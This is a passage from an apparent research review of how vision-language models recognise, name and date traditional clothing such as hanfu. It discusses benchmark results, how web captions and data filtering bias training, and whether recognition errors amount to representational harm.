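| Ships | 841 | 1744–1999 | 18.1 |
| Musical instruments | 436 | 1715–2009 | 32.9 |
| Aircraft | 69 | 1893–2017 | 14.3 |
| Weapons and ammunition | 15 | 1939–2003 | 33.5 |

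Cars and phones make up 87 percent of the pictures, so the overall error mostly reflects those two classes. If every class counted equally, the average error would be about 17 years. Cars and phones also have product names and launch dates, which captions may mention, so a vision-language model could recognise a particular car and recall its year without judging its style.

Traditional clothing is probably more like musical instruments, which rarely have a launch date and can keep the same form for generations. A method with an error of 33 years could still distinguish Tang clothing from Ming. But no picture in TIME10k shows an object from before 1715, so we can't tell from these results whether the method works for either dynasty.

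Tekaya and colleagues also projected the embeddings of the 325 years into three dimensions. The years form a curve that runs roughly in order from 1700 to 2024, and the pictures they added lay close to it. When they reduced CLIP's embeddings to one dimension, the order of the years had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true order, where 1 is perfect.

They then fitted a smooth curve through the years and dated each picture by the nearest point on it. This lowered one CLIP model's average error from 9.5 to 8.8 years at best, but didn't help EVA-CLIP. About 13 dimensions, out of at least 512, were enough for this, but three were too few. When *TimeLineXR* (Tekaya, Passecker and Zeppelzauer, 2026) turned the curve into a three-dimensional display, CLIP's error rose from 9.0 to 15.3 years.

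The curve consists of text embeddings, so it is weaker evidence of visual knowledge than it looks. A text encoder could place sentences containing "1850" and "1851" close together because they differ by only one digit, without any information about how things looked in those years. The accuracy on pictures is better evidence.

### An early comparison of embeddings and answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can Vision-Language Models be a Good Guesser?*, compared how well photographs can be dated from embeddings and by generative models. Their collection, WikiTiLo, has 6,296 photographs from 1826 to 2021, sorted into four periods. They left the image encoder unchanged and trained a linear probe, a classifier that scores each period with a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. With the best CLIP encoder, the probe chose the right period 92.7 percent of the time. Two early generative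 models, OpenFlamingo and LLaMA-Adapter V2, managed only 28 to 58 percent, depending on the prompt.

The probe was trained on about 5,000 labelled photographs, which explains part of this difference. But the encoder inside the two generative models reached 76 percent by matching images with text, without extra training, so the generative models evidently failed to use information that their encoder had extracted. Both models are long obsolete, so this result doesn't show what current models do.

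The information did not necessarily come from clothes, either. CLIP's accuracy fell when the researchers converted the photographs to greyscale, and a probe on an ordinary image classifier reached 81 percent accuracy.

The same method would work for hanfu. If a model can't name mamian skirts but a linear probe on its embeddings can separate them from other pleated skirts, the model's encoder must encode the difference.

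### Asking with a name and asking with a picture

Several experiments have compared how well models answer questions about an object when it is named and when it is pictured. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest one on cultural matters, CulturalBind, which covers 1,090 concepts and 3,216 images. One question asks in which region people commonly play the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, at weddings. In the visual version, the model is given a picture of the instrument, and "this wind instrument" replaces the name in the question. The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest model of each family.

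| Model | Fact, given the name | Fact, given the picture | Name, given the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 38.9 | 20.1 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.1 | 28.1 | 36.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.2 | 33.7 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.7 | 40.2 | 44.6 |

All four models did much worse with the picture. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, 27.5 points, but Nikandrou and colleagues had removed the questions that GPT-5.2 could answer without the image. Removing them probably lowered its visual score more than the other models' scores.

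Failure to recognise the object could explain all of GPT-5.2's drop. If the model had to name the object before recalling the fact, and the two steps were independent, it would score about 30 (0.446 × 0.677). It scored higher, at 40, perhaps because it recalls facts best about the objects it recognises, or because it can sometimes answer without the exact name.

Larger models improved more on text than on pictures. From Gemma 3 4B to 27B, the score for describing a named concept rose by 29 points, and the score for recognising it in a picture rose by 11. CulturalBind has no separate category for clothing, and food and drink make up 40 percent of its concepts.

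*Tanawpamana* (2026) found a similar gap for heritage sites in the Philippines; models gave a site's area much more reliably from its name than from a picture. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of everyday cultural knowledge, found the opposite, with 12 models averaging 70 percent on questions with images and 52 percent on text-only versions. The paper attributes the difference to extra clues in the images. A text-only score is therefore not always an upper limit on what a model can do with a picture, since a photograph of a robe may also show a shop sign that reveals the country.

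### Recognition or missing facts?

CulturalBind suggests that recognition is the main obstacle, and Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, reached the same conclusion with newer models. They gave 1,257 questions about people, places and other things shown in pictures to four models that reason before answering. On average, 76.3 percent of the errors came from misidentifying the subject. Replacing the image with the subject's name fixed 84.9 percent of those errors, or about 65 percent of all errors.

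In another experiment, Min and colleagues inserted a sentence into the models' reasoning shortly before the models first named a wrong subject. A distinctive clue, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised accuracy by 13.3 points, while a general description of the picture raised it by only 2.1. The clues were strong hints, because the researchers kept only those that let another model identify the subject without the picture. But the models had already identified each of these subjects correctly in some attempts, so the clue helped them find a name they could already link to the picture. For a mamian skirt, the equivalent clue would describe the flat front panel. If this clue helped, the model had probably overlooked the panel or not treated it as important.

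Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (July 2026) found in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* that missing facts were the larger problem. They tested four open models on celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and separately on plants and animals. If a model recognised the subject but answered the question wrongly, they asked again with the name included. The percentages below are shares of all questions, and the ranges cover the four models.

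| Outcome | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 9–23 | 6–26 |
| Recognised it, but answered correctly only when given the name | 14–21 | 13–21 |
| Recognised it, but answered wrongly even with the name | 37–38 | 51–64 |

The two studies used different models and questions, but much of their disagreement probably comes from how they defined recognition. Min and colleagues checked whether a model's own reasoning identified the right subject. Vo and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, and a model passed if it accepted the right name and rejected three others chosen at random from the same category. A model could pass by accepting "mamian skirt" and rejecting "trousers" and two other garments, even if it could never produce the name itself. The naming test for hanfu should therefore ask models both to produce the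 name and to accept or reject suggested names, with similar skirts among the wrong ones.

The middle row of the table covers cases where a model has learned a fact but can't retrieve it from the picture. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) proposes isolating these cases by keeping only questions for which the model identifies the subject and answers correctly when the question names that subject. The researchers also repeat each question with a meaningless image, such as random pixels, to find answers that the model can guess. This check matters for questions about dynasties because "Ming" is often a good guess.

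Recognition is less of an obstacle for famous buildings. The best model in ChinaHeritaQA named nearly all the sites but often got the dynasty wrong. An ordinary jacket is harder to recognise than the Great Wall, so clothes seem more likely to follow the CulturalBind pattern.

### Putting a labelled example in the prompt

Showing a model a labelled reference picture can reveal whether it lacks only the name of a feature. If the model can't identify a mamian skirt on its own but can after seeing a labelled photograph of a different one, it must be able to detect the cut.

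*CROPE* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested whether extra information helps models recognise culture-specific objects, using 1,060 yes-or-no questions about whether a picture shows a particular object. When the correct answer was no, the object named in the question was similar in appearance or use to the one pictured. The researchers added a Wikipedia summary, a captioned picture or both to the prompt. Of the seven open models that could take both, only two did better with this help than without it. These models had at most 11 billion parameters. The researchers didn't try the extra material on GPT-4o, which already had an F1 of 89 without it.

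People who were mostly unfamiliar with the objects did benefit from having both the summary and the picture, so the material was informative enough to help. On a sample of 100 questions, their F1 was 73 with the summary alone, 75 with the picture alone and 81 with both.

The models may still have registered the details. When the wrong names came from a different category, such as a drink instead of an animal, most models did better with the summary or only slightly worse. They could use the text for coarse distinctions but not for fine ones. A longer prompt with several pictures may also have hurt their performance. Going from two reference pictures to three lowered the score for all but one of the models tested with more reference pictures.

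A version for hanfu could control for this by adding an equally long prompt with a labelled photograph of an unrelated garment. If the mamian photograph helped more than the unrelated one, the model would be using the example. The reference skirt should differ from the test skirt in colour and background, or the model could match those instead of the cut.

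## How training data favours common and modern images

When a model fails to detect, name or date a mamian skirt, part of the cause is probably the pictures and captions it was trained on. Most of these come from the web, where pictures of suits must vastly outnumber pictures of Ming-style jackets and few captions mention a collar.

### What a model can learn from a vague caption

Contrastive training works by lowering a number called the loss. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, give the formula for SigLIP, a widely used model of the same type as CLIP:

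loss = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log(1 + exp(zᵢⱼ × (b − t × (xᵢ · yⱼ))))

Here n is the number of image–text pairs in the batch, xᵢ is the embedding of image i, and yⱼ is the embedding of text j. Both embeddings have length 1, so xᵢ · yⱼ is their cosine similarity. The label zᵢⱼ is 1 if image i and text j are a pair and −1 otherwise. The model learns t, which sets how strongly a difference in similarity counts, and b, which shifts the level of similarity that counts as a match. The two sums run over every image and every text in the batch.

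The model's score for one pairing is s = t × (x · y) − b. A real pair adds log(1 + exp(−s)) to the sum, and a false pair adds log(1 + exp(s)). At a score of 5, a real pair adds 0.007 and a false one adds 5.007.

Suppose a batch contains a photograph of a Tang-style outfit and one of a Ming-style outfit, both captioned "woman in traditional dress". Identical captions have identical embeddings, so the model gives a photograph the same score, s, with either caption, although one pair is labelled a match and the other a mismatch. The two loss terms for each photograph add up to log(1 + exp(−s)) + log(1 + exp(s)), which is lowest at s = 0, where it equals 1.386. Representing the dynasty can't reduce the sum below this minimum, because the caption is the same for both outfits.

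If the captions are "woman in Tang dress" and "woman in Ming dress", a model that separates the two styles can score 5 on the right caption and −5 on the wrong one, which reduces its loss per photograph to 0.013. If a third caption reads "man in traditional dress", the model can also lower the loss by representing whatever distinguishes the men's pictures from the women's, though that could be a beard rather than a robe.

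Two photographs with identical captions will rarely land in the same batch, but the shared text still pulls both towards the same point. CLIP's loss takes a different form, comparing the scores of all the texts in a batch for each image, so identical captions tie. A generative model trained to predict captions also can't learn "Ming" from a caption that lacks the word. A model can still learn about dynasties from other training data, but a vague caption doesn't help it do so.

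### Why captions leave out the name of the garment

People who write captions seldom list everything they can see. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) explain this using the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, under which speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The researchers searched for several kinds of information in the captions of LAION-2B, a web dataset used to train many open versions of CLIP, and checked samples by hand. They estimate that only 0.1 percent of the captions express a spatial relation such as "left of", and 0.2 percent a relation in time such as "before the game". By comparison, 3.2 percent contain the word "black".

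That last figure matters for clothing. For *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) inspected texts containing "black" or "white" in a similar web collection and found that the words overwhelmingly described clothes. The training data therefore includes many examples of garments described by colour. Neither team counted words for collars or dynasties, but these are very probably much rarer.

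Caption writers include more detail when asked. Kamath and colleagues found that captions for the same photographs contained two to three times as many mentions of number and position when the instructions were more demanding. The writers had evidently noticed these details the first time but not thought them worth mentioning.

People describing a picture may leave out a garment's name because they are local and find it too obvious, or because they are outsiders and don't know it. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compares Dutch, German and English descriptions of the same pictures. For a picture of the Tuileries Garden in Paris, three Dutch describers mentioned Paris or a landmark there, and one of them named the garden. None of the German or American describers identified the place, and they wrote about a pond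 or a fountain instead. The paper also describes an earlier comparison in which English-speaking describers called a woman Asian and Chinese describers called her middle-aged. These hand-picked examples illustrate the two tendencies but do not measure them.

Non-Westerners can also be vague about things from other cultures. In *Mapping Written Words to Spoken Words in a Different Language* (2026), English speakers named baseball, golf or bowling, while Hindi speakers often said only "game" or left the sport out.

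A relative might caption a photograph of a woman in a sari "my aunt at the market", and a tourist might caption it "woman in traditional dress". Neither caption would help a model learn the word "sari". Hanfu fits this pattern less well because few Chinese people wear it every day, so it isn't too ordinary to mention. A shop that sells a Ming-style skirt also has good reason to name the style, though it will usually do so in Chinese.

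Traditional dress may also prompt people to name a group without naming the garment. Van Miltenburg and colleagues found that, in all three languages they studied, people describing images tended to mention ethnicity when the subjects wore traditional outfits, such as Scotsmen in kilts. A model trained on such captions would learn which country an outfit comes from but not which century. This would be consistent with the AnachroBench results, where scores are better on country than on period.

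*Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (Berger and Ponti, 2024) compared captions in 31 languages and found that Japanese captions mention clothing far more often than English ones. A dataset limited to English captions may therefore leave out descriptions of clothing as well as foreign words for it.

Models trained on such captions write similar ones. In *CIC* (2024), a paper on culturally aware captioning, cultural elements made up only about 1.5 percent of the captions from three standard models of the time. For one of them, BLIP2, the share was 2.7 percent on Western pictures and zero on African ones.

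### How accuracy rises with the number of examples

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how a model's accuracy on a concept relates to the number of training examples of it. They counted examples of 4,029 concepts from 27 existing tests in five training collections. An example counted only if the caption contained the word and an image-tagging model detected the concept in the picture. They compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

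The relation was log-linear: performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of examples was multiplied by ten. As a formula:

accuracy = a + k × log₁₀(number of examples)

Suppose a training collection has a million captioned pictures of suits and a thousand of mamian skirts, and that k, the gain in accuracy from each tenfold increase in pictures, is 10 percentage points. This value is invented for the example, since the real one varies by model and test. Suits have a thousand times as many pictures, which is three tenfold increases, so the model would be 30 points less accurate on the skirts, say 55 percent compared with 85 percent on suits.

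Making the whole collection ten times larger would raise the score for mamian skirts to 65 and the score for suits to 95, leaving the gap at 30 points. The gap would narrow only once the suit score approached 100 percent. Adding a thousand pictures of mamian skirts would raise the skirt score by three points, while adding a thousand pictures of suits would raise the suit score by only 0.004 points. Collecting more pictures of rare garments is therefore far more efficient than enlarging the whole collection, although matching the suit score would still take 999,000 more pictures of skirts.

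Vague captions further reduce the number of useful examples, because a picture counts as one only if its caption names the garment. If only one in twenty of the thousand captions named the skirt, that number would drop to 50 and the predicted accuracy would fall by another 13 points.

This correlation could arise because training collections contain near-copies of the test pictures, especially for common concepts. Udandarao and colleagues checked this by removing the 50 million examples most similar to the test pictures from a collection of 200 million and analysing a model trained on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear relation remained. The same relation appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts.

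It is harder to rule out that models struggle with rare things for reasons other than rarity. The researchers collected pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, and 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on them than on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. But the rare concepts included the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which look much like other snakes and birds. A tan collar is likewise small as well as rare. Separating the two explanations would require training several models, each on a different number of examples of the same concept.

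The gap was smaller in more capable models. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. The study dates from 2024 and tested even older models, so it doesn't show how large the gap is today.

### What filters remove

Web captions are often wrong or meaningless, so developers filter them. A language filter keeps only image-text pairs with text in a chosen language, usually English. A CLIP filter uses an existing CLIP model to compute the similarity between each image and its text, and discards pairs that score below a threshold.

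Hong and colleagues examined what this second filter removes. They applied it to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a public web collection, and kept the top 30 percent, following the standard recipe. In a sample, English made up 36 percent of the texts, and 48 percent of the English pairs passed. English would therefore make up about 57 percent of what remained:

(0.355 × 0.48) / 0.30 = 0.57

Only about 20 percent of pairs in other languages passed the filter. The CLIP model behind it had learned from English text, so the filter selected by language even though nobody had designed it to.

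Websites with country addresses outside the West also tended to have low pass rates. The difference between Western and non-Western countries was smaller among English texts alone and didn't always appear, so language probably explains much of the overall difference. When CLIP grouped the faces, pictures of Asian people passed least often, but pictures of Black and Latino people passed more often than those of white people. Hong and colleagues also warn that some groups' pictures may come from websites with better captions, in which case even a neutral filter would produce differences.

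Most of the websites with the highest pass rates were stock-photo agencies and online shops, which presumably show mainly modern clothes. Newer web addresses passed somewhat more often than older ones, though the researchers could find a date for only 23 percent of the addresses they checked. This is at best weak evidence of a bias towards modern subjects, since a recent page can show clothes from centuries ago.

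A CLIP filter might score a vague caption higher than an exact one. If the filtering model has never learned the term "mamian skirt", it may give a photograph of one a similarity of 0.21 with that name and 0.27 with "woman in traditional dress". At the threshold of 0.243 that Hong and colleagues used, the filter would discard the exact caption and keep the vague one. These similarities are made up, but anyone with a few hundred labelled hanfu photographs could measure the real ones in an afternoon.

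### English-only training

Pouget and colleagues tested the effect of a language filter by training three groups of three SigLIP models on image-text pairs from a large web collection. They trained the first group on only the English pairs, the second on the pairs in all languages, and the third on those same multilingual pairs with the text machine-translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion pairs during training. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

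| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Find the caption for a COCO photograph | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Everyday objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Country of a GeoDE photograph, after ten examples per country | 16.4 | 26.3 | 26.2 |

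Training only on English data raised scores on ImageNet and COCO, whose pictures are mostly Western, and lowered them on more diverse tests. The groups of models differed only in their training data, so this is good evidence that the English-only filter caused the change.

The size of the effect depends on the test. Without translation, adding the other languages improved the two object tests by only 0.2 and 0.3 points, within the variation between repeated runs. The paper's claim of significant gains on all the diverse tests therefore holds only for the translated data. The effect is much clearer in tests of recognising landmarks or the country where a photograph was taken, and these are probably closer to traditional dress than household objects are. One English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, much as another model might mistake a hanbok for a kimono.

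Translation probably helped because the tests used English names. For hanfu, it could both help and hurt. A translated shop caption might call a mamian skirt a "horse face skirt", and a model would then learn to associate the garment with a name that English speakers rarely use.

Pouget and colleagues used both kinds of data, training a model on the translated data and then briefly fine-tuning it on English data. It matched the English-only model's score on ImageNet and did slightly better on landmarks.

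### A hundred billion pairs

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a much larger dataset would include more of the rare material. The researchers trained SigLIP models on 1, 10 and 100 billion unique image-text pairs, in all languages and with minimal filtering. Each training run used 100 billion examples in total, so pairs in the smaller datasets were repeated many times. The table gives the largest model's accuracy in percent, calculated as 100 minus the published error rate.

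| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 Western-oriented tests | 72.7 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| Average of 6 culturally diverse tests | 53.3 | 58.3 | 60.5 |
| Landmarks | 51.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Country of a Dollar Street photograph, after ten examples per country | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |

Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion image-text pairs did not improve the average score on Western-centred tasks, but it raised the average on culturally diverse tasks by more than two points. Each tenfold increase in data added about five and a half points on identifying the country where a photograph was taken, consistent with a log-linear relation. On landmark recognition, most of the gain came from the first tenfold increase. The second added one point, a small gain by ordinary standards for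 ten times the data.

The same researchers also trained smaller models on three collections of 5 billion image-text pairs each. One was a random sample of English pairs, one was filtered with CLIP, and one was filtered with a model the team had trained on raw web data. Since the collections were the same size, any difference between the resulting models comes from which pairs each collection contained.

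| Test | Random English sample | CLIP filter | The team's own filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the Western-oriented tests | 76.8 | 77.9 | 76.6 |
| Average of the culturally diverse tests | 50.5 | 45.0 | 38.2 |
| Landmarks | 55.8 | 53.6 | 29.8 |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 50.6 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Country of a Dollar Street photograph | 27.5 | 17.2 | 12.2 |

Filtering with CLIP raised the Western average by one point and lowered the diverse average by more than five. Most of that loss came from identifying where photographs were taken, where scores fell by 8 to 10 points, compared with about two on landmarks and household objects. The team's own filter lowered landmark scores far more but raised scores on household objects. The effect of quality filtering on cultural tasks evidently varies with the task and the filter, and a filter trained on data in many languages isn't necessarily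 safer than CLIP.

It isn't clear how much this affects the systems people talk to. When Wang and colleagues built their image encoders into the generative model PaliGemma, they found no consistent gain from more data. In one of two set-ups, the average scores over about 40 tasks were 75.1, 73.7 and 75.3 for 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs. Few of the tasks had much to do with culture, so they could have missed an improvement in recognising dress.

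The mix of languages in the collection may be one cause of confusion between East Asian garments. Japanese accounted for 8.8 percent of the web pages, Chinese for 3.5 percent and Korean for 2.5 percent. If pictures of dress follow the same proportions, the training data would contain more kimono labelled by name than hanfu or hanbok, and a model might default to "kimono" in uncertain cases. This is a guess that would be easy to check by counting the three words and the pictures paired with them.

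### Famous buildings and obscure ones

How often a particular object appears on the web may matter, as well as how often its type does. In *Beyond Memorization*, Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this with YearGuessr, a collection of 55,546 photographs of buildings from Wikipedia. The buildings stand in 157 countries and date from 1001 to 2024. The researchers measured each building's fame by the number of views its page received in a year. The table shows the percentage of a model's dates that were within five years of the correct one.

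| Model | Fewer than 100 views | More than 100,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.2 | 58.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.0 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.9 | 34.2 |
| CLIP, without further training | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, trained on YearGuessr | 16.6 | 12.7 |
| YearCLIP, trained on YearGuessr | 20.2 | 12.4 |

Gemini's two scores are consistent with 172 right answers out of 710 and 66 out of 113, so chance can't explain the 34-point gap. Szu-Tu and colleagues conclude that the model recognises famous buildings and recalls their dates from memory, but has to estimate the age of obscure ones from their appearance.

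The best evidence for this comes from the models trained on YearGuessr. That training didn't include the test buildings, so the models had to rely mainly on style, and they did worse on the famous ones. If famous buildings were easier to date by eye, these models should have done better on them too. CLIP, which has no language model to supply historical facts, also did worse on famous buildings.

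This doesn't settle the matter, because the trained models learned mostly from ordinary buildings. A famous cathedral or temple may look unlike anything in their training data, while Gemini has presumably seen a much wider range of architecture. Famous buildings may also differ in age from obscure ones, and Gemini's error varies greatly with age, averaging 18 years for buildings from 1900 to 1950 and 274 years for those from 1000 to 1150. Comparing famous and obscure buildings of the same age would remove this problem. It would be better still to ask Gemini to name each building too, and check whether its advantage disappears for famous buildings it can't name.

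Scarce training data may well contribute to the larger errors on old buildings, but part of this apparent bias towards modern ones comes from measuring error in years. A model that answered "1900" every time would be off by at most 50 years for buildings from the first half of the 20th century and by at least 750 years for the oldest group. Gemini did much better than that on the oldest buildings, so it was not just giving a modern date by default.

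In the collection, 63.3 percent of the images are from the Americas, 22.5 percent from Europe and 6.3 percent from Asia, so an overall score is a poor measure of performance on Asian architecture. Gemini's date estimates were off by an average of 24 years in the Americas, 39 in Asia, 58 in Europe and 63 in Africa. Europe's poor result doesn't fit a simple bias towards the West, and may reflect its larger share of medieval buildings.

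Few individual garments are famous, so the models are probably influenced by the fame of a clothing style rather than of a particular garment. For example, they tend to answer with a famous dynasty.

### Testing the causes on clothing

Researchers have trained otherwise comparable models to test three of these causes: caption language, quality filtering and the number of different image-caption pairs. There is also some evidence from training that omissions in captions matter, since Kamath and colleagues improved models' reasoning by fine-tuning them on captions that mention what people usually leave out. The evidence linking accuracy to a concept's frequency or a building's fame comes mainly from comparing things that also differ in other ways. None of the training experiments reported a separate score for clothing, so applying their results to hanfu means extrapolating from landmarks, household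 objects and photographs of places.

A fairly small experiment could test this directly. Researchers could remove every mamian skirt from a web collection, then train several small models that differ only in which photographs are put back: 20, 200 or 2,000 captioned with the skirt's name, or 2,000 captioned "woman in traditional dress". If frequency is the main factor, accuracy on new photographs should rise about as much from 20 to 200 as from 200 to 2,000. If the 2,000 photographs with vague captions helped no more than adding none, the missing name would be the cause. If even 2,000 exact captions made hardly any difference, the more likely cause would be the encoder's limited ability to represent fine detail, which more pictures of the same kind might not fix.

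## When recognition errors are unfair or harm how groups are represented

A model that attributes a Ming-style skirt to the Tang makes an error, but the error may not wrong anyone. Papers about such errors often call them unfair or harmful without explaining why. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, point out that the great majority of articles on algorithmic harm don't define the term.

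### Gaps, disparities and harms

A knowledge gap is something a model can't identify, such as a tan collar. An accuracy disparity is a difference in how accurately a model handles two groups or their belongings. A model that can name 40 percent of Chinese collar types and the same share of European ones has a gap but no disparity. A model that can name 40 percent of the Chinese types and 90 percent of the European ones has both.

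Neither percentage establishes that people were harmed. Harm also doesn't require a disparity, since a model that is equally accurate for every culture could still insult someone by calling their wedding clothes a costume.

Hanfu-Bench is evidence of a gap, but Zhou and colleagues tested only Chinese dress, so their scores can't show that models do worse on hanfu than on, say, Victorian dress.

Researchers usually divide harms into allocative and representational ones. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes this distinction from a 2017 paper by Solon Barocas and others and applies it to image-tagging systems. An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly deprives members of a group of an important opportunity or resource. For example, an online marketplace would cause allocative harm if its model misclassified hanfu as fancy dress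 and the marketplace hid a shop's listings as a result. A representational harm occurs when a system's output affects what people believe or feel about a group, and therefore the group's standing in society. For Katzman and colleagues, the harm is that the output helps reproduce a hierarchy that casts some groups as inferior to others.

Many recognition errors, such as confusing Tang dress with Song dress, don't lower the standing of any living group. Labelling the dress of one of China's ethnic minorities as hanfu is more plausibly harmful than the reverse, because the Han are the majority there. Calling hanfu a kimono might also be harmful in a country where Chinese people are a minority.

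Katzman and colleagues describe four types of representational harm. In the table, the examples of demeaning and erasing are theirs.

| Type | What the system does | Example from clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reifying | Treats a social group as natural and fixed | Labels everyone in a skirt "female" |
| Stereotyping | Applies an over-generalised belief about a group | Labels anyone in a poncho "farmer" |
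| Demeaning | Suggests that a group deserves less respect | Tags a religious group's wedding clothing "costume" |
| Erasing | Fails to recognise a group or things bound up with its identity | Doesn't apply the tag "person" to people in hijabs |

They also suggest ways to measure each type. To test for demeaning tags, a researcher could edit a cheongsam, a close-fitting Chinese dress, into a photograph and check whether the system adds the tag "costume". To test for erasure, a researcher could check whether the system names dishes from richer countries but tags dishes from poorer ones only as "food".

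The food test suggests that generic answers about clothing should be judged together as well as one at a time. In a single caption, "traditional dress" is a mild error, since it is true. But if a model consistently writes "trench coat" and "tuxedo" for Western clothes and "traditional dress" for everything else, the pattern is a form of erasure, even though every caption is accurate.

The four types may not cover every harm. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) describes earlier work that found existing lists of harms inadequate outside the West. The paper itself documents exoticism in generated images.

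### From errors to harm in four premises

The argument that recognition errors harm groups needs four premises:

1. Models misidentify the dress of some cultures more often than that of others.
2. Dress carries group identity.
3. People use the models where labels matter, such as in archives, teaching, search and moderation.
4. A wrong label in such a place erases or demeans the group.

If all four are true, models harm the groups whose dress they know least.

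There is decent evidence that models make more errors about some cultures than others. In CulturalVQA, for example, GPT-4o did much better on questions about Brazil than on those about Nigeria. But such scores combine clothing with other subjects, and the questions about one country may be harder than those about another. A fairer comparison would use garments equally familiar to local people, such as a hundred from each country that nine in ten locals can name.

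Some dress is also part of a group's identity. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, chose the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment, as one of two objects meaningful to the identity of Kerala in southern India. The dispute over hanbok indicates that people see it as part of their national identity.

However, identity is usually tied to a whole garment rather than its parts. Mistaking a hanbok for a kimono has much more to do with nationality than mistaking a tan collar for a round one. Most of the errors in Hanfu-Bench therefore don't involve features tied to identity. Even a whole garment may not express identity, since one person may wear hanfu out of pride in being Han and another because the skirt is pretty.

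There is less evidence about what happens when models' labels are used. Katzman and colleagues note that image tags are commonly used to describe pictures to blind people and to help users search photo collections and the web. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better models could contribute to heritage preservation and historical education, but they do not document such use. Katzman and colleagues also give the example of Tumblr, whose ban on adult content removed posts from queer communities. A filter can evidently remove a group's material by mistake, but this case did not involve dress. No published study seems to follow a wrong garment label from a model into a catalogue or lesson and then to the people who read it.

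The best evidence that such labels would hurt comes from focus groups described in *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023). The 36 participants knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well, and looked at pictures from four image generators. They described frustration and grief when others confused their culture with another. One Bangladeshi participant had grown up constantly having to explain that they weren't Indian. Another worried that Bangladeshis raised abroad would lose their identity because they are less aware of the differences.

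These accounts make the harm plausible but don't establish it. The participants described years of being misidentified by other people, and they saw pictures the researchers had selected. All of them spoke English, and many were academics. Qadri and colleagues also didn't measure whether the pictures changed what anyone else believed about Bangladeshis, which is the effect the definition of representational harm requires.

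People disagree about what counts as harm. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), most participants found it problematic that image generators default to Western norms, and some called it a representational harm. But some accepted that an ambiguous request needs a default, as long as it isn't always Western.

The strongest objection to this argument is that a harm has to leave people worse off than they would otherwise have been. For example, a model might label an archive's 1,000 unlabelled photographs of hanbok, calling 700 of them "hanbok" and 300 "kimono". A search for "hanbok", which used to find nothing, would now find 700 pictures, but the other 300 would turn up as Japanese. For people interested in Korean dress, this is arguably better than having no labels, though it is much worse than the work of a Korean curator.

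The model may well be a better choice than a volunteer without special knowledge. In Hanfu-Bench, GPT-4o and Doubao did better than the people who didn't know hanfu.

One reply to this objection is that a model's errors are less varied than people's. A hundred volunteers will make different mistakes, and other volunteers will notice some of them. A model that defaults to "kimono" will do so in every archive that uses it, and its captions may end up in the training data of later models. The objection is therefore stronger for a single picture than for a system that millions of people use.

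On present evidence, the argument that recognition errors are unfair or harm how groups are represented is most convincing when models consistently misidentify whole garments, for example by labelling a minority's clothing as the majority's throughout a large collection. The argument is weak for errors about a garment's collar or dynasty.

### Gender is not a neutral label

Asking about gender can raise more ethical problems than asking about the dynasty, although benchmarks treat gender as the easy, non-cultural question. In Hanfu-Bench, the gender label describes whom an outfit suits, and the only options are male and female. As a question about convention, this is as legitimate as asking for the period. A museum label might, for example, explain that men wore a certain robe.

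The problem arises when a system applies its answer about the clothing to the wearer. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) reports that every model tested agreed with human annotators on a person's gender more than 94 percent of the time. That figure measures agreement about how people look, with two genders to choose from. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) argue that systems meant to detect gender often classify people by visible features that correlate, at best, with sex. Katzman and colleagues treat even apparently perfect gender tagging as a sign of reification, because nobody can reliably determine gender from appearance.

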